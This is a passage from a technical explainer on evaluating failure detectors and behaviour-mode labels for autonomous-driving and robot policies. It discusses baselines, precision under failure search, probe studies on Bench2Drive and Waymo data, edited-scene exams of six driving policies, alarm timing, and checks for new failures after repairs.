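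Elapsed time needs the same treatment. Successful robot attempts end early, so almost every attempt still running at a late step is a failure, and a detector can look accurate just by tracking time. Rogers and colleagues therefore compare their detector with a baseline that guesses the more common outcome at each step. The equivalent for a car is to compare a failed run with a successful one at the same point on the same route.

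Searching for failures also changes the precision. In the example, the label comes on in 40% of failures and 8.1% of successes. If a search produced a test set in which half the runs fail, the label's precision would be 83%. If one run in a thousand fails, its precision would be 0.5%, so only about one warning in 200 would be correct. Precision measured on a searched set therefore doesn't show what the precision would be in ordinary driving. If a cell has too few runs, an engineer can safely run more of the scenarios in which the mode comes on, as long as nobody selects the runs by their outcome.

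### What studies of driving policies have found

At least two studies from 2026 connect the internals of learned driving policies to failures in closed-loop simulation, but there are many more methods for producing labels. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that the work on sparse autoencoders for driving planners doesn't make this connection to failures. In 2025, Gerstenecker and colleagues complained that most studies that induce failures in driving models don't investigate how the failures came about.

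Liang and colleagues ran three end-to-end models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, on Bench2Drive. These models keep separate internal vectors for other road users, for the car itself and for the map. A small probe learns one direction of risk for each of these three sources and gives every vector $n$ a score $\ell_n$. It then combines the scores as

$$g=\tau\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n/\tau}\Big)$$

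where $\tau$ sets how far the highest scores dominate. One dangerous pedestrian can therefore raise the alarm even among fifty harmless vehicles, whereas a plain average would dilute the signal. The probe trains on 132 routes, with 44 for validation and another 44 for testing.

On DriveTransformer, the probe scored a frame from the two seconds before a failure higher than another frame 83.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a monitor that looks for sudden changes in the car's plans. But with both set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of frames, the probe caught 49.7% of failures and the simpler monitor 50.5%. At that setting, the probe did warn slightly earlier. Its average lead was 0.70 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught, which is about long enough to stop from 30 km/h with hard braking. A 5% false-alarm rate means three seconds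 of alarm in every minute of uneventful driving. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for these figures on the test routes.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what driving policies represent before a near-collision. They trained policies by imitation and by reinforcement learning on Waymo recordings, without camera images, and used linear probes to extract the network's predictions of where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The reinforcement-learning policy covered 99% of the distance to its goal, but the policies often predicted the critical vehicle's position too late. Removing other vehicles at random also made the driving worse, although an emptier road should be easier, so the policies were relying on some irrelevant vehicles.

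Jeon and colleagues then changed the activations so that a wrong prediction became correct, and the car's plan became safer. This links a particular internal error to the plan. However, they decoded the plan from the activations with another probe, and they report fewer collisions in these decoded plans, not in the driving itself.

Neither study tests a readable behaviour mode. The closest test comes from robot arms. Ahmed and colleagues choose names for SAE features from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", and keep a name only if it is right at least 90% of the time that the feature is active on new attempts. In OpenVLA, some names stayed accurate on a task that was not used to choose them. An alarm that used only the named features of $\pi_{0.5}$ separated failures from successes about as well as one that used all the activations (0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect), with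 half the false alarms.

The names were much less useful for diagnosis. A language model used the record of active features to write a note on each failure, and it identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every stage at which a task can go wrong. An engineer testing a driving label should report both whether it predicts a failure and whether it predicts the right type.

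### Diagnosing policies with edited scenes

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from behaviour instead of internal features. They ask whether a small set of edited images can show how a policy will behave in a new place before anyone has built a simulator or driven a test fleet there. They test six published policies: three planners that combine sensor data into a bird's-eye view (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three VLAs (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5).

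Each test starts with a recorded frame that has a pedestrian near the car's path. One edit removes the pedestrian, and another darkens and tints the image to look like night. A separate object detector checks the edits. It found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. Two distances then summarise the policy's reaction:

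$$F=\bar D(X^O,X^R),\qquad I=\bar D(X^O,X^N)$$

Here $X^O$, $X^R$ and $X^N$ are the plans for the original, pedestrian-free and night-style images, and $\bar D$ is the average distance between two plans over 2.5 seconds. A policy that reacts to pedestrians but not to lighting should have a much larger $F$ than $I$.

The study has no list of crash types. It separates the reasons for a good or bad score with five measures, which it calls exams:

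- Exposure is how far the policy plans to drive, relative to the human driver.
- Hazard sensitivity is how much safer the plan becomes when the policy can see a pedestrian it would otherwise come too close to, from −1 to 1.
- Scaling is whether that benefit grows with the danger.
- Specificity is how steady the plan stays when the removed pedestrian required no reaction. A plan that doesn't move scores 1, and one that moves 0.4 metres scores 0.45.
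- The lighting ratio is the average $F$ divided by the average $I$.

| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
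| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

The last column compares each plan with the pedestrian's recorded movements. The result was nearly the same whether or not the policy could see the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive mostly avoids pedestrians by planning to drive only half as far as a person would. AutoVLA plans a normal distance and doesn't yield. The recorded human driving scores 0.57 for hazard sensitivity, far above all six policies. Darkening the image moved every policy's plan two to four times as far as removing the pedestrian did.

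Yang and colleagues looked for avoidance in a separate set of 246 scenes from Singapore. They counted a plan as avoiding the pedestrian only if it moved at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Across all six policies, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path in 787 cases. Only 15 of these (1.9%) showed avoidance.

This alarming figure depends on an artificial set-up. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so Yang and colleagues gave the policies a false speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. The images still came from the original recording, so a policy that compares successive frames would receive images that contradict the stated speed. At the true speeds there was one avoidance in 53 cases, which is the same rate, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive. The tests are also open-loop,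 so they don't count a reaction that comes half a second later, when the pedestrian is closer.

### Testing a label in new places and new versions

Yang and colleagues' test of transfer is a good model for testing mode labels. They examined 88 frames from Boston, wrote down seven predictions with a rule for judging each one, and only then analysed 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test covered five policies and excluded Alpamayo-1.5 because it came out after they had registered the predictions.

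Four predictions held. Lighting outweighed the pedestrian for every policy, the policies kept a similar order by exposure and by specificity, and SimLingo again collided most. Only 60% of the exact values stayed within their Boston intervals, below the 70% that Yang and colleagues had required. The specificity result is limited evidence, because the rank correlation was exactly the required 0.60, and a random order of five policies would do as well about one time in six.

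In an exploratory comparison, specificity in Boston predicted how often each policy would keep clear of pedestrians in Singapore, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was only 0.09 for the policies' ranking on the NAVSIM leaderboard, but 0.81 for a count of planned collisions with pedestrians on the original nuScenes frames. A simple count on relevant scenes was therefore about as good as specificity at predicting which policies were risky, although the edited scenes also help to explain why.

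The number of frames needed differs greatly between the exams. Fourteen were enough to settle the lighting result for every policy, and 51 were enough to settle the exposure result for the four policies that differ clearly from a human driver. Hazard sensitivity could need between 57 and 1,326 frames, because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. Relevant cases are also scarce when testing mode labels, as the cell with four failures shows.

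Mode labels are harder to transfer to a new version of the policy than to a new city. Retraining can rearrange the latent space, so a detector that reads particular activations may stop working even if the car behaves as before. The engineer should first run the frozen detector on the new version. If it fails, the engineer can refit it the same way and repeat the failure count to see whether the mode is still risky. Liang and colleagues tested their trained probes on new routes, but they fitted a separate probe to each of their three policies, so their results don't show that a detector still works after retraining.

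### Labels that come on too late

A label that comes on once the car is already skidding will have excellent precision but no value as a warning, and the scoring method can hide this. Liang and colleagues include the frame of the crash itself among the frames their probe should flag, so its frame-by-frame accuracy partly reflects recognising a crash in progress. Their count of failures caught is stricter because it includes only failures flagged before the event.

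Most alarms in Ahmed and colleagues' study came after the onset. On OpenVLA, only 7–21% of the alarms from their best version came earlier, and on $\pi_{0.5}$ the median alarm came 10 steps after the onset. They see having few early alarms as a strength, because an alarm before anything has gone wrong may reflect some other difference between attempts. That is a fair point about what the features detect, but a driver needs the warning in time to act.

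Rogers and colleagues measure this directly with a point of no return. They save the simulator's state at intervals, let the robot continue from each state several times, and find the point after which it succeeds in no more than about one attempt in ten. The alarm's threshold then determines how many warnings arrive before that point:

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
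|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The method would suit a car if all of these settings were replaced and one other change were made. Rogers and colleagues let the same policy continue, so their point marks where that policy can no longer recover, although another controller might. For a car, the engineer should instead hand over to whatever would really take control, such as an emergency braking system, and find the last moment at which it still prevents the crash.

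### Failures without a label

In the invented example, 36 of the 60 failures happened with the mode off. Reporting only the label's precision would hide them. The engineer should list these failures, see which other modes were on, and look for a pattern that could become a new label. Any new label needs to be tested on fresh runs, because it will fit the failures used to create it.

Some failures leave nothing in the activations to label, as with the cyclist that Motional's experimental planner apparently never received as an input. Other failures happen too early for an alarm to catch. On a physical robot that stacked cups, Ahmed and colleagues' best alarm caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the alarm had learned to recognise.

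A general alarm for unfamiliar inputs can partly fill this gap. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes two older ones. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder to reproduce normal driving images and warns when the autoencoder reproduces a new image badly. ThirdEye computes a similar score from the policy's attention maps. Neither needs examples of failures, but both can raise alarms in unfamiliar scenes that are safe and miss crashes in familiar ones.

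### Simulated images

A detector fitted to activations from real camera images may behave differently on simulated ones. Yang and colleagues' lighting results show how sensitive policies can be to appearance alone. They also tested SimLingo, which learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, on real images. When its plan changed substantially, the plan moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this to the difference between simulated and real images.

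Rendering from real recordings reduces the difference between simulated and real images but doesn't remove it. Cao and colleagues use a partly automatic filter to discard reconstructed scenes that look poor, but an image can look fine to a person and still shift a network's activations. The engineer can check for this by rendering a recorded scene from the original camera's exact position and running the detector on both images. If the mode label changes in 15% of the pairs, for example, a mode's failure rate in simulation can't be applied to the road.

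### Repairs that cause new failures

After a label leads to a repair, the engineer has to check for new failures as well as the old ones. Bulat and colleagues tested a robot navigation policy that stopped at blocked gaps in only one of three families of scenarios. Two fine-tuned versions passed cleanly through more of the open gaps but no longer stopped at any blocked ones. Removing three SAE features from GTRS caused a milder version of this problem, since the car stayed on the road more often but made less progress.

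A lower total can hide such a trade. If failures fall from 60 to 45 in 1,000 runs, the repair may have fixed 15 and caused none, or fixed 40 and caused 25. The engineer can count the fixed and new failures by rerunning the same scenarios with the same random seeds. The engineer then needs to sort the new failures by type, because 25 collisions with pedestrians would rule out the repair, but as many needless stops would only be a nuisance.
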